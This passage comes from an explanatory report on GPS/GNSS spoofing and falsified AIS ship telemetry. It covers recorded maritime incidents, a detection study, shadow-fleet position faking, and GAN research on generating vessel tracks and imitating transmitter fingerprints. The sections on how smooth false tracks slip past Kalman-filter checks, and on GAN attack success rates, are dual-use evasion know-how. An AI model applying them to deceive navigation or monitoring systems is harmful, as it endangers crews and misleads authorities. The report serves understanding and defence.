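The yacht and road experiments were targeted attacks, in which the false position followed the victim's real movements. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz, 2025) contrasts these with regional spoofing, which sends one set of false signals to every receiver in range. A targeted attacker has to estimate the victim's position and the timing of the true signals, and errors in those estimates can reveal the attack. A regional attacker needs almost none of this information, but each victim's computed position jumps when the attack starts and again when it ends.

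Regional spoofing can make many ships compute the same false position. If all the false signals come from one antenna, a ship 3 kilometres away receives every one of them 10 microseconds late. Because the delay is the same for every satellite, it changes only the clock error in the pseudorange equation. A ship 10 kilometres away gets a different clock error but computes the same position. In 2017, for example, receivers on more than two dozen ships in the Black Sea placed them all at one airport, as Zorri and Kessler recount.

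Many of the victims of spoofing may not be the intended targets. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that some Gulf states may be spoofing signals along their own shores to divert Iranian-designed drones, even though this also disrupts their own ships, aircraft and delivery drivers. The area affected depends on the receiver's height as well as the transmitter's power. Yachting Monthly gives a rule of thumb of about 80 miles at sea level, beyond which the Earth's curvature blocks the signal. The signal reaches much farther at an airliner's cruising altitude.

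Researchers can rarely study regional spoofing outdoors, because the law generally forbids such transmissions. Jammertest, an annual event in Norway, is an exception. In 2024, its organisers broadcast false signals from a mountaintop over the village of Bleik and nearby roads. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that the signals misled an inexpensive receiver on a car roof, and that the receiver returned to normal soon after the spoofing stopped.

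## GPS spoofing of ships: recorded cases and measurements

Most of the evidence that spoofing affects ships comes from AIS. A ship's AIS unit broadcasts whatever position its receiver computes, so anyone who collects the broadcasts can see a spoofed ship appear to jump onto land or cross the sea at an impossible speed. The broadcasts don't show who sent the false signals, why, or how the crew reacted, so those parts of most cases are inferences.

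### The Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, 2017–2019

In June 2017, the tanker Atria was anchored off the Russian port of Novorossiysk, but its GPS receiver showed it at Gelendzhik Airport, 20 nautical miles away. Receivers on at least two dozen other ships showed the same location. This is strong evidence of spoofing, because unrelated receivers don't all fail in the same way. Zorri and Kessler call it the first large-scale public case of GPS spoofing at sea. Russian responsibility is an inference, but a wider pattern supports it. In 2019, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US research organisation, linked nearly 9,900 spoofing incidents in the Black Sea, Crimea, Russia, Syria and elsewhere to the Russian military.

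The evidence that the Stena Impero was spoofed is much weaker. In July 2019, this British-flagged tanker suddenly turned north in the Strait of Hormuz and entered Iranian waters, where Iranian patrol boats seized it. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reported at the time that Iran had probably spoofed the ship, and Zorri and Kessler present the incident as an early example of combined GPS and AIS spoofing. The turn and the seizure are documented, but Zorri and Kessler offer no receiver data or false track. Their only evidence of spoofing is the turn, and armed boats could also have ordered the ship to make it. The test on the White Rose of Drachs showed that false signals can lead a crew off course, but not that anyone did this to the Stena Impero. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation, discussing more recent incidents near Iran with Yachting Monthly, described the idea that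 Iran uses spoofing to draw ships into its waters as "speculation".

In the same month, the US-flagged Manukai reported false GPS and AIS readings in the port of Shanghai, where other ships seemed to jump around on its display. Analysts later found that many false positions in the area formed circles, which they nicknamed "crop circles". China is one of the chief suspects, according to Zorri and Kessler, but it isn't possible to tell from the circles alone who was responsible.

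### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Before the grounding, its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south and began moving in a new direction, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. The article says the crew became disoriented, the damage cost millions of dollars, and the salvage took over five weeks.

Unlike the subtle deception on the yacht, a jump of hundreds of miles is obvious. The danger was probably that the crew had no reliable position while close to shallow water. Many ships no longer carry paper charts, and mariners interviewed by the article's author and colleagues often had no procedure for dealing with false GPS readings. They also found it hard to distinguish interference from an equipment fault.

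The false track and the grounding are both on record, and it is reasonable to infer that the first caused the second. However, several trade-press reports on the accident called the spoofing "suspected" or the ship a "likely" victim. Ship-tracking data alone can't show whether the crew made some other mistake.

A month later, the oil tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle collided off the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Hunt's CNN report, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, Faragher and an analyst at the maritime intelligence company Windward consider electronic interference a likely factor, but Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to GNSS interference, and puts their total cost at close to $100 million, including repairs, salvage and delayed cargo.

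### Long Beach, January 2026

GPS interference with ships doesn't always come from an attacker. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach in California reported GPS outages by radio. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes the AIS records, in which the positions of at least seven ships jumped, one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another ship's transmissions stopped for nearly an hour. Aircraft and fixed reference stations on land also recorded anomalies, so the fault was not in the ships' equipment.

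Six days later, the local harbor safety committee recorded in its minutes that a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward think it was a test at the Point Mugu Sea Range, though they say the data leave some doubt. The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of such tests, but many crews may not have known about this one.

It is also unclear whether the test involved spoofing. Haley and Goward describe the jumps as consistent with spoofing, but jamming would explain the outages and perhaps the jumps too, since a receiver that can barely pick up the satellites may compute erratic positions. The most dramatic jumps lasted only a few minutes, visibility was good, and every affected ship reached port safely.

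### The Gulf since 28 February 2026

GPS interference was already disrupting shipping in the Gulf before the Iran war. In June 2025, Windward counted about 1,600 affected vessels, including small craft, in one weekend, and QatarEnergy reportedly stopped moving tankers at night near one port, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). In October 2025, Qatar temporarily suspended vessel navigation because of GPS disruption, according to the law firm HFW.

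Within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, navigation systems were placing ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Hunt reports that Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships affected on that first day in the waters of Iran, Oman, Qatar and the UAE. Elsewhere, however, Windward gives the same figure for the first two weeks of the war.

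Two other tracking companies also found large-scale disruption, but their counts differ. Starboard Maritime Intelligence counted at least 1,000 affected ships early in the war, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation problems*. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 ships by 3 March, in 1,735 events that typically lasted three or four hours.

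It is uncertain who is responsible for the interference. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) describes Iran as the main source, whereas Starboard's analysts told The Insider that the UAE and Qatar might also be interfering with signals to protect themselves from guided weapons. Both could be right, since all sides use interference against drones and missiles. The National also reports that Iran has particularly targeted tankers and container ships, whereas Hunt reports that commercial vessels are not the target.

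False positions also corrupt the records that companies and governments use to monitor shipping. PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* reports Windward's finding that 393 of the 642 transits of the Strait of Hormuz that appeared in AIS data for August 2026 never happened. Independent measurements showed that real traffic was only 1.2 per cent lower during interference than during quiet periods. If a ship appears to have stopped in Iran, its bank or insurer may also ask about sanctions.

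The same interference could delay a rescue. Some lifejackets carry beacons that switch on in the water, compute a GNSS position and transmit it. Faragher told Hunt that a beacon activated in a spoofed area would very probably send the wrong location.

### Finding spoofing in ships' tracks

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched for spoofing worldwide instead of starting from known incidents. They analysed AIS data from over 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. Most of the data came from Spire Global, which collects AIS broadcasts by satellite.

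They first examined each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicted its next position on the assumption that it would keep the same speed and heading, and the software flagged any report that failed one of three tests:

- **Deviation:** the reported position was more than 5 kilometres from the predicted one.
- **Speed:** the ship was moving faster than 60 knots.
- **Land:** the position was on land, beyond a 1-kilometre margin along the coast.

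If a ship travelling at 20 knots sends two reports three minutes apart, the second position should be about 1.9 kilometres further along its course. If it is 9 kilometres further, the residual is about 7 kilometres and the report fails the deviation test.

The researchers set these limits well above ordinary errors. Signals that reflect off nearby surfaces can shift a GPS position by a few hundred metres, and a severe solar storm usually causes errors of only tens of metres. Large commercial ships normally travel below 30 knots, and fast patrol boats reach about 45.

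A single failed report could be a glitch, so the software confirmed an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window failed a test. For a ship with one report per minute, that means at least 21 out of 30. The episode ended after two hours without a failure.

The second stage compared ships with one another, because a regional transmitter affects many ships at once, while a broken AIS unit or self-spoofing, in which a crew falsifies its own reports, affects only one. For each episode, the researchers drew a line between the last normal position before it and the first normal position after it, then looked for places where the lines of different ships crossed. At least five crossings within a search radius of 50 kilometres, based on their estimate of a ground-based transmitter's range, could form a zone. They then removed ships whose episodes never overlapped with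 another ship's, and kept zones where the activity persisted or recurred.

The crews are unlikely to have falsified their reports together, because the median zone included ships of five types from 30 flag states, and 72 per cent of them followed the same pattern of displacement. To test for false alarms, the researchers ran the software on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ships in each port, and the errors came mainly from faulty AIS units or from several ships sharing one identity number.

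The same 31 zones appeared when the researchers varied the distance limit between 2 and 10 kilometres. Some other settings affected the results more, particularly for zones with 12 or fewer ships.

### Thirty-one zones

The software found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, or about 0.7 per cent of the vessels in the study. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, and just over half of the affected ships had only one. The researchers graded the 31 zones by the strength of the evidence for spoofing.

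| Evidence | Zones | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive pattern, with outside corroboration | 13 | East Asian seas (6), Black Sea (4), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Distinctive pattern, without outside corroboration | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
| Suggestive only | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Atlantic and Adriatic (2) |

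The first two groups make up the 22 zones with strong evidence. False tracks most often formed straight lines or circles. Off Gaza, the reported positions of dozens of ships jumped to the same airport in Jordan, and the researchers matched peaks in these jumps to escalations in the fighting. This is consistent with air defence against drones, although it is fairly easy to match peaks to events in a war with frequent escalations.

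Several of the researchers reviewed each zone and agreed on a grade by judgment, knowing which zone it was. One of the five North Sea and Baltic zones had an irregular pattern and a single short burst of activity, which fits the study's description of suggestive evidence better than the grade it received. Regrading it as suggestive would reduce the total from 22 to 21 and leave the 13 corroborated zones unchanged.

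The Gulf of Mexico is the most surprising zone without corroboration. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there appeared to jump north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues found the same event in public US government data, so it wasn't an error in Spire's records. They suggest that a military test or operation may have caused it, and the Long Beach incident makes a test more plausible. But activity near the Canary Islands also rose sharply that day. One coastal transmitter couldn't reach both places, so the timing may be a coincidence, or the two events may share a cause other than spoofing.

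The number of ships counted as affected depends heavily on the criterion. Under the 30-minute rule, the Gulf of Mexico zone included 13 ships at its peak, compared with 1,196 if a single failed report was enough. The equivalent figures for the Black Sea are 902 and 2,297.

Raymaker and colleagues call their measurements a lower bound on spoofing because their strict rules exclude four kinds of real activity: shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, periods in which fewer than 70 per cent of points fail, and attacks on a single ship. The rules would have missed the slow drift used against the White Rose of Drachs, because the shift was too small and only one ship was affected, and the Long Beach jumps, because they were too brief. They might also miss a false track that jumped once and then moved smoothly at a normal speed, because the Kalman filter would soon start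 to follow it. The study also covered only about ten weeks. The total is therefore probably too low, but these omissions don't make the nine suggestive zones any more certain.

### The Red Sea before the MSC Antonia

On 21 January 2025, the bulk carrier Charmous was in the Red Sea when its AIS position jumped onto a straight line running northeast from Port Sudan. At least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. Raymaker and colleagues compared these false tracks with the one the MSC Antonia broadcast before it ran aground in May and found the tracks followed the same latitude to the fifth decimal place.

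A difference of one in the fifth decimal place of latitude is about 1.1 metres on the ground. Two unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce such a close match, so the same source was probably operating in January and still operating, or operating again, about four months later (five, according to the study). This strengthens the case that the MSC Antonia's false position came from outside the ship, but adds no evidence about the crew's decisions.

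The researchers argue that monitoring could have identified the danger in advance. They found the pattern afterwards in recorded data, so the study doesn't test how useful a live warning would have been. Many ships in the 31 zones had no known accident, and a map of persistent interference would show a crew where to expect false positions but wouldn't predict which ship would run aground. The researchers make a similar argument about the Strait of Hormuz, where they found sustained interference over a year before the 2026 war.

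### Who counts the incidents

The most recent worldwide figures come from Windward. According to PortNews, it counted an average of 5,131 incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, up 0.9 per cent from the previous quarter, and 124,235 different vessels affected, up 11.7 per cent. Ship & Bunker's *Q3 Was the Most Dangerous Quarter for Global Shipping* (2026) gives the same number of vessels, but it also relies on Windward's report. Windward calls all these incidents "jamming", a term it also uses for false positions.

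These figures are hard to reconcile with Windward's earlier ones. A rise of 11.7 per cent to 124,235 implies about 111,000 vessels in the second quarter, but Windward's *Top 9 Maritime Risks From Q2 2026* gives 171,286 for that quarter, which would make the third quarter a fall of 27 per cent. The same report gives 262,117 vessels for the last quarter of 2025, while another Windward publication gives about 6,700. The company has evidently counted in different ways, so its figures can't show a reliable trend unless they come from a single series.

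Windward, Starboard and Lloyd's List Intelligence sell tracking or risk information to the shipping industry, so they have a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. The Georgia Tech researchers and UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a Royal Navy centre that collects reports from merchant ships, do not sell such information. The table shows how much the counts depend on what each source counts.

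| Source of count | Period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windward, via PortNews | July–September 2026 | Vessels affected worldwide | 124,235 |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence, via Hunt | 28 February–3 March 2026 | Vessels affected in the Iran war | 655 |
| UKMTO | January–28 August 2026 | Reports sent in by ships | 618 |
| Raymaker and colleagues | Late November 2024–early February 2025 | Vessels with sustained impossible movement | 2,663 |

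Windward's total is nearly 50 times that of the Georgia Tech study. Interference may have grown considerably between the two periods, but a looser definition could also account for much of the difference. Windward's total would be about a third of the 379,416 vessels in Spire's worldwide feed.

UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), which covers the Red Sea, the Gulf and nearby waters, lists only 24 reports of GNSS interference in the 30 days to 28 August, but 26,358 anomalous AIS positions in the last seven of those days alone. Many crews evidently don't report interference, and one ship can produce many anomalous positions. UKMTO found that both kinds of evidence indicated interference in the same areas. Reports remained below their March peak, and UKMTO judged that physical attacks were then a greater concern than electronic disruption.

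A witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National. Windward counted only 640 transits visible on AIS in that whole month, so the daily figure can't refer only to ships passing through the strait. It probably includes ships waiting or trading elsewhere in the Gulf.

The number of false meetings can grow faster than the number of ships. On 20 March 2026, Windward detected 356,773 apparent ship-to-ship meetings that never took place. If Windward counts every pair of ships that seem to be together, 100 ships at one false position would produce 4,950 meetings, and about 845 ships could produce the whole day's total.

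### What the interference costs

Cost estimates are less certain than the counts because few isolate the effect of false positions. Fugro, a Dutch seabed survey company, lost €25 million in earnings during 2026 because of disruption linked to the Iran war, Lhomedet and Terroy report in *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit*. Jamming stopped some of its survey work, but the total also includes losses from restrictions on vessel movements and from clients changing their plans.

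A seven-day loss of GNSS would cost shipping, ports and fishing about £1.5 billion, according to a UK government assessment reported by PortNews. Ports account for £1.31 billion of this and ships for £183 million. The estimate is for a complete outage, so it is a poor guide to the cost of spoofing, which may leave some ships with a usable position and others with a false one that nobody notices.

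### Generative models and autonomous ships

None of these cases is known to have involved a generative model or a fully autonomous ship. AIS records can't rule out a generative model, because they contain the position the receiver computed, not the signal that misled it. But an attacker doesn't need a generative model to make every ship in a region appear at the same airport or on the same straight line. The false tracks in these cases were often highly unrealistic but still disrupted navigation.

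The ships in the main cases had crews, some of whom recognised the problem and reported it by radio. On an uncrewed ship, software or an operator ashore would have to recognise it. The incidents show that autonomous ships will encounter false positions in ordinary commercial waters, but give no direct evidence of how the ships' navigation systems would respond.

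## Falsified telemetry: ship reports, generated tracks and imitated radio signals

Most of the false positions in the Gulf and the Black Sea probably came from misled GPS receivers. A ship's AIS reports can also be false when its GPS receiver works correctly, and nobody who picks up the broadcast can detect this from the message alone.

### What an AIS message contains

Every few seconds, a ship under way broadcasts its position, course and speed, the direction its bow points, how fast it is turning, and whether it is sailing or moored. Every few minutes, it sends a longer message with its name, type, dimensions, draught, destination and expected arrival time. Both messages contain a nine-digit number that identifies the transmitter, so receivers can join successive reports into a track.

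Kessler and Zorri write in *AIS Spoofing* that engineers designed AIS in the 1990s, when security was not a major priority. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so any suitable radio can use any ship's number. They are also unsigned, so a receiver can't detect whether someone has altered them. Nothing in a message confirms the ship's position, and it doesn't include the full date and time of transmission, so a recording of an old voyage looks like a live broadcast. Kessler and Zorri give the example of an electronic chart of the Florida coast from April 2024 that shows about a dozen ships. Two are replays of ships that passed in early 2021, and nothing on the chart distinguishes them from the rest.

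A nearby ship can check a report against its radar, but a tracking company may have only the AIS data.

### Three faults that look alike on a map

A false track on a map can have three quite different causes.

| Fault | The ship's GPS receiver | Source of the false data | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled receiver | Computes a wrong position | A false satellite signal from outside the ship | Many unrelated ships nearby shift at the same time |
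| Self-spoofing | Works correctly | The ship's own crew or operator | Satellite images show the ship somewhere else |
| Ghost ship | None, because no ship is there | Anyone with a transmitter or access to the data feed | Images show empty water, or the real ship in port |

AIS data sometimes contain a clue that a track is false. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking platform MarineTraffic concluded that satellite interference had caused the pattern, partly because the tracks didn't match the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from a compass, while its position and course come from GNSS, so a false satellite signal changes the track but not the heading. A crew that invents its reports can make the two agree, so a matching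 heading doesn't prove that a track is genuine.

### Tankers in two places at once

A crew can hide a ship by switching AIS off, but a false track also provides evidence that the ship was somewhere else. A 2023 New York Times investigation, carried by The Seattle Times as *‘Spoofing’ and U.S. insurers*, found three tankers that reported sailing west of Japan on at least 13 voyages while they were loading oil in Russia. One, the Cathay Phoenix, was 250 miles north of its reported position, where a satellite image showed no ship. The likely motive was to keep their insurance, since Western insurers must drop a client that carries Russian oil sold above the sanctions price limit.

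In October 2026, the Financial Times reported a newer version of the practice in the Black Sea. LB.ua summarised the report in *Російські танкери "тіньового флоту" підробляють координати щоб уникнути атак України* (2026). Ollie Ballinger of University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers broadcasting false positions hundreds of kilometres from where they were. Six of them broadcast two positions at once. On 27 August, the tanker Pirop reported positions both near the Bosphorus and about 800 kilometres away, elsewhere off the Turkish coast. Some tankers briefly broadcast their real positions, as they had to do to pass through the strait, while still sending a fixed false position near its entrance.

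Interference with a GPS receiver is a poor explanation for this, because a receiver computes only one position at a time. The tankers repeated identical coordinates, and all their position messages carried the same time, 08:13 UTC, which suggests that they used the same kind of device. Since AIS doesn't authenticate senders, an outsider could in principle have broadcast the second position in a tanker's name. But the 12 tankers had the same reason to hide, so their operators are the more likely source.

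Tankers in this trade have long falsified AIS data to evade sanctions. These ones may instead have been trying to avoid Ukrainian drones, but that motive is inferred. Ukraine said in late September that it had hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence told the newspaper that the behaviour was new for sanctioned tankers in the region.

A ship can also report its true position under a false identity. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes a "handshake", in which a tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil passes close to a fishing vessel and the two exchange AIS identities. Each identity's track continues from almost the same spot, so a test for impossible movement would miss the swap. A radar image or a passing crew could still reveal that the "fishing vessel" is the size of a tanker. *The imitation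 game* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that AIS manipulation has increased north of Scotland and west of Ireland as tankers avoid the English Channel.

### Warships that never left port

In June 2021, AIS data showed the British warship HMS Defender and the Dutch warship HNLMS Evertsen sailing from Odessa towards Sevastopol, close to a Russian naval base in Crimea. Kessler and Zorri report that photographs and other evidence placed both ships at their dock in Odessa the whole time. Warships are easy to impersonate because they usually don't broadcast AIS, so no genuine track contradicts the false one. Kessler and Zorri suggest that someone may have wanted to pressure NATO countries or to create evidence of NATO aggression for a Russian audience, but the data don't identify the sender.

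In an earlier case, false tracks showed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships heading for the Irish Sea. Analysts checked satellite images and found none of the six there.

Besides these false tracks of real ships, someone has also invented whole groups of vessels. A 2022 study by Campbell, Isenor and Dais Ferreira used machine learning to identify a large group of fabricated ships that seemed to be crossing the Atlantic, according to *Generation of Vessel Track Characteristics Using a Conditional Generative Adversarial Network (CGAN)* (2024). Such ships mainly corrupt records when they appear in the middle of an ocean, but near a port they could make an autonomous vessel change course unnecessarily if the vessel's software gave AIS more weight than radar.

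A forged track can serve its purpose without fooling everyone for long. Kessler and Zorri point out that a crude one may cause confusion when it matters, even if analysis exposes it days later.

### Why smooth false tracks are harder to detect

A sudden jump in reported position produces a large residual in a Kalman filter, but a smooth false track can avoid this. Suppose a ship sailing at 12 knots reports its position once a minute. The real ship holds its course while the reported track turns 30 degrees away at the same speed. The first false report is only about 190 metres from the predicted position, and the residuals shrink once the filter adapts to the new course. After an hour, the reported position is 11.5 kilometres from the real one. None of these reports would fail a test for sudden deviations, because a real ship making an ordinary turn would produce the same residuals.

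If the ship resumes reporting its true position when the false one is 11.5 kilometres away, its reported position jumps. To avoid this, the forger has to plan a false route that rejoins the real one at a plausible time. A ghost ship avoids this problem, since it has no real track to rejoin.

Other evidence can expose a false track even when it looks smooth. In 2022, the tanker Kapitan Schemilkin broadcast that it was circling in Greek waters while it visited a mooring near Malta and later a power plant in Northern Cyprus. According to *How a Russian oil tanker tried to conceal its location*, a Financial Times report reprinted by STL.News, satellites sometimes picked up the ship's signals while over a part of the Mediterranean that didn't match its reported position, and radar images showed that the ship wasn't there. The tanker had also broadcast Malta and Northern Cyprus as its destinations.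 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked on the case, said that false tracks vary widely but are generally getting more realistic.

### Tracks from a generative model

A forger can draw a smooth track without machine learning, but a generative model could help make the track typical of a certain kind of ship in a certain place. Kessler and Zorri note that a ship at sea can't hold exactly the same speed for long, so constant speed is a warning sign. The false track of the two warships was also remarkably straight. A model trained on real traffic can learn how speeds, routes and destinations vary and how they are related. For example, a cargo ship and a yacht might both travel at 6 knots, but they tend to start and finish in different places.

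The CGAN study trained such a model on US Coast Guard AIS data from in and near the Juan de Fuca Strait, between Canada and the United States. The model is a conditional GAN, so the researchers could use a label to choose between cargo ships and pleasure craft. The training data for July 2022 contained 5,137 daily summaries, each with five numbers: the ship's average speed, and the latitude and longitude of its first and last positions that day. The trained generator turned random numbers and a label into summaries for ships that don't exist.

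The researchers wanted the data for defence and security monitoring. Real records are scarce in the Canadian Arctic, and the unusual events that a monitoring system should detect are rare everywhere. Generated ships can fill both gaps, and their labels are correct because the researcher chooses the label before generating the ship. To check that the generated data was useful, the team trained ship classifiers on it, tested them on real data, and described the results as promising.

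The generated tracks are far from convincing. The model produces only two endpoints and an average speed, while a ship that reports every ten seconds sends 8,640 positions a day. It also does not account for coastlines, ice or speed limits, so the straight line between the endpoints could cross an island. The researchers describe the model as a first step towards generating complete tracks. They knew of no earlier work that used GANs to generate tracks for non-existent ships, although others had used them to fill gaps of several minutes in real tracks and to predict how a ship would manoeuvre.

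The false tracks in the cases above can be explained more simply, as a fixed point, a straight line, a circle or a recording of a real voyage. Larger counts suggest that crude methods are common. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports 280,123 spoofing incidents in data from Pole Star Defense, a company that sells ship-monitoring services. In 70 per cent of them, a ship broadcast one fixed false position. Another 27 per cent involved an invalid or implausible identity number. Regional interference may have caused some of the fixed positions, because it can also make ships' receivers give a single false location.

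Generated tracks are a concern because of what the models could do, but none of these cases provides evidence that anyone has used one for deception. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because an AIS record doesn't show how the sender produced the positions. Investigators who found a realistic false track could prove that the ship was elsewhere without learning whether a person, a recording or a model had supplied the route. The Coast Guard records are public, so a forger could train a generator on the same traffic that a detector was trained to treat as normal.

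### Imitating a transmitter's radio signal

Generative models can also imitate the radio signal that carries a message. Small manufacturing differences make every transmitter distort its signal slightly differently. A receiver can learn these distortions and use them as a fingerprint, which offers some protection for older systems whose messages carry no cryptographic proof of origin. An attacker who copies the message perfectly may still fail the fingerprint check, because the attacker's own transmitter distorts the signal differently.

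Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, tested in simulation whether a GAN could fool a receiver's neural network that had learned to recognise one transmitter from very short transmissions. The network accepted only 7.9 per cent of random signals from another transmitter. Replaying the genuine transmitter's recorded signals raised the attacker's success rate to 36.2 per cent, because a replay keeps some of the original pattern. However, the second transmitter and the different path through the air also affect the replayed signal.

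For the GAN attack, the researchers ran the two networks on separate radios. The attacker's transmitter acted as the generator. A second radio, placed almost next to the target receiver, acted as the discriminator and reported to the transmitter whether it could tell the imitation from the real signal. After training, the target accepted 76.2 per cent of the imitations.

The attack's success rate fell to 56.2 per cent when the attacker's transmitter was moved to twice its original distance from the genuine one without retraining. A longer study by Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, found that adding antennas to the attacker's transmitter raised the success rate to 88.6 per cent with two and 100 per cent with four, while adding them to the receiver helped the defender. In the 2019 experiment, the receiver's network had never trained on replayed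 or generated signals, so the 76.2 per cent success rate applies to a defender who isn't expecting the attack.

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with real radios against SatIQ, a fingerprinting system for the Iridium communication satellites. They used a public collection of 1.7 million recorded Iridium messages. Their GAN altered each message before transmission to cancel the marks that the attacker's radio would add. The signals travelled through cables and a device that imitates the effects of a wireless link, rather than over the air.

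The table gives SatIQ's equal error rate. This is the percentage of attack messages it accepts when its acceptance threshold is set so that it rejects the same percentage of genuine messages. A rate of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Link between attacker and receiver | Simple replay (%) | Replay altered by the GAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1 | 41.9 |
| Emulated rural link with a clear line of sight | 26.4 | 39.8 |
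| Emulated city link with no line of sight | 26.4 | 26.5 |

The GAN helped the attacker a great deal on the clear wireless link, but it didn't help on the obstructed one, where distortion from reflections was too strong for it to cancel consistently. Even without a GAN, the system had to reject about a quarter of genuine messages on the wireless links to block about three-quarters of replayed ones. In these tests, a fingerprint was therefore weak proof of identity even against simple replay.

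Smailes and colleagues also attacked the stored examples that SatIQ compares new messages against. If SatIQ updates these examples over time, an attacker can shift them by sending a series of messages, each only slightly different from the last, until SatIQ accepts the attacker's transmitter. They tested this attack on recorded data with full knowledge of the model, and say they don't yet know whether it would work with ordinary radio hardware.

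The same GAN's discriminator can also serve as a defence, because it was trained to distinguish attacks from genuine messages. It detected replays with an equal error rate of 0.4 per cent, even when the researchers swapped in other radios of the same model. The rate rose to 15.9 per cent against a type of radio absent from its training data, compared with 7.7 per cent for the original SatIQ. A defender would therefore have to train it on many kinds of attacking hardware.

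### Why these results don't carry over to GNSS or AIS

Most attackers on ships and cars don't need a GAN to imitate a transmitter's fingerprint. Ordinary AIS receivers don't check fingerprints, so they accept a forged message however its transmitter distorts the signal. Ordinary civilian GPS receivers don't check them either, and the code they look for is publicly known.

Spoofing GNSS involves a further difficulty because a GPS receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, whereas an Iridium receiver must identify who sent a message. Even a perfect imitation of one satellite's hardware would not let an attacker control the arrival times.

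The experiments would matter more if receivers began to use fingerprints as a defence, and researchers have already explored them for GPS. Even then, success rates from one system wouldn't predict those for another, because the signals differ and the attacker's model learns the effects of a particular radio and path. A moving ship or car keeps changing the path, and in Shi and colleagues' simulation the attack's success rate fell by a quarter when only the attacker had moved.

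### False reports from cars and trucks

Some cars broadcast their position and speed to other vehicles and to roadside equipment, much as ships do with AIS. These broadcasts can be false in the same three ways: a car may pass on a position from a spoofed receiver, its owner may falsify its reports, or someone may send messages for a car that doesn't exist. A message reporting that a nonexistent car is braking hard just ahead could make a real vehicle brake if its software acted on the message without confirmation from a camera or radar.

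The standards for these messages provide for digital signatures, which AIS lacks. A signature shows that an approved unit sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it can't show that the reported position is correct. In Jiménez and colleagues' tests in Madrid, the false reports came from a genuine radio unit whose receiver had been spoofed, so a valid signature would have made them look more trustworthy.

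A well-known cargo theft shows how easily people confuse false telemetry with false satellite signals. In November 2024, two trucks carrying 24,000 bottles of tequila, worth more than $1 million, left Laredo, Texas, for a warehouse in Pennsylvania and never arrived. In *GPS spoofing helps in $1,000,000 theft of celebrity tequila* (2024), the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, called it a truck hijacking using GPS spoofers. Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* also cites it as an example of intentional GPS spoofing.

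CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year*, the most detailed account, describes a fraud rather than a hijacking. Criminals posing as trucking companies won the job through a chain of subcontractors, hired drivers who believed the work was legitimate, and directed them to Los Angeles. Meanwhile, the logistics company's GPS tracking falsely placed a truck near Washington, D.C., and later within a couple of miles of the warehouse. Emails about a breakdown and a video of the broken-down truck were also fake. Police later recovered 11,000 bottles.

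CBS News doesn't explain how the thieves faked the tracking. Transport Topics' *Guy Fieri’s Tequila Stolen in Double Brokering Scheme* says investigators found the thieves had "spoofed GPS data", which could mean a false satellite signal or false data sent to the tracking service. The thieves didn't need to mislead the trucks' navigation, because the drivers were going where they had been told to go. The faked tracking deceived the people monitoring the shipment remotely, so the case is good evidence of falsified telemetry but weak evidence of an attack on a GPS receiver.

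## Tests of attacks on the perception of autonomous vessels

Researchers have tested attacks on camera and radar perception far less on vessels than on cars. A group at the University of Plymouth in England has run the most complete tests on real craft, attacking the detectors on its own uncrewed boats.

### What a ship's camera has to find

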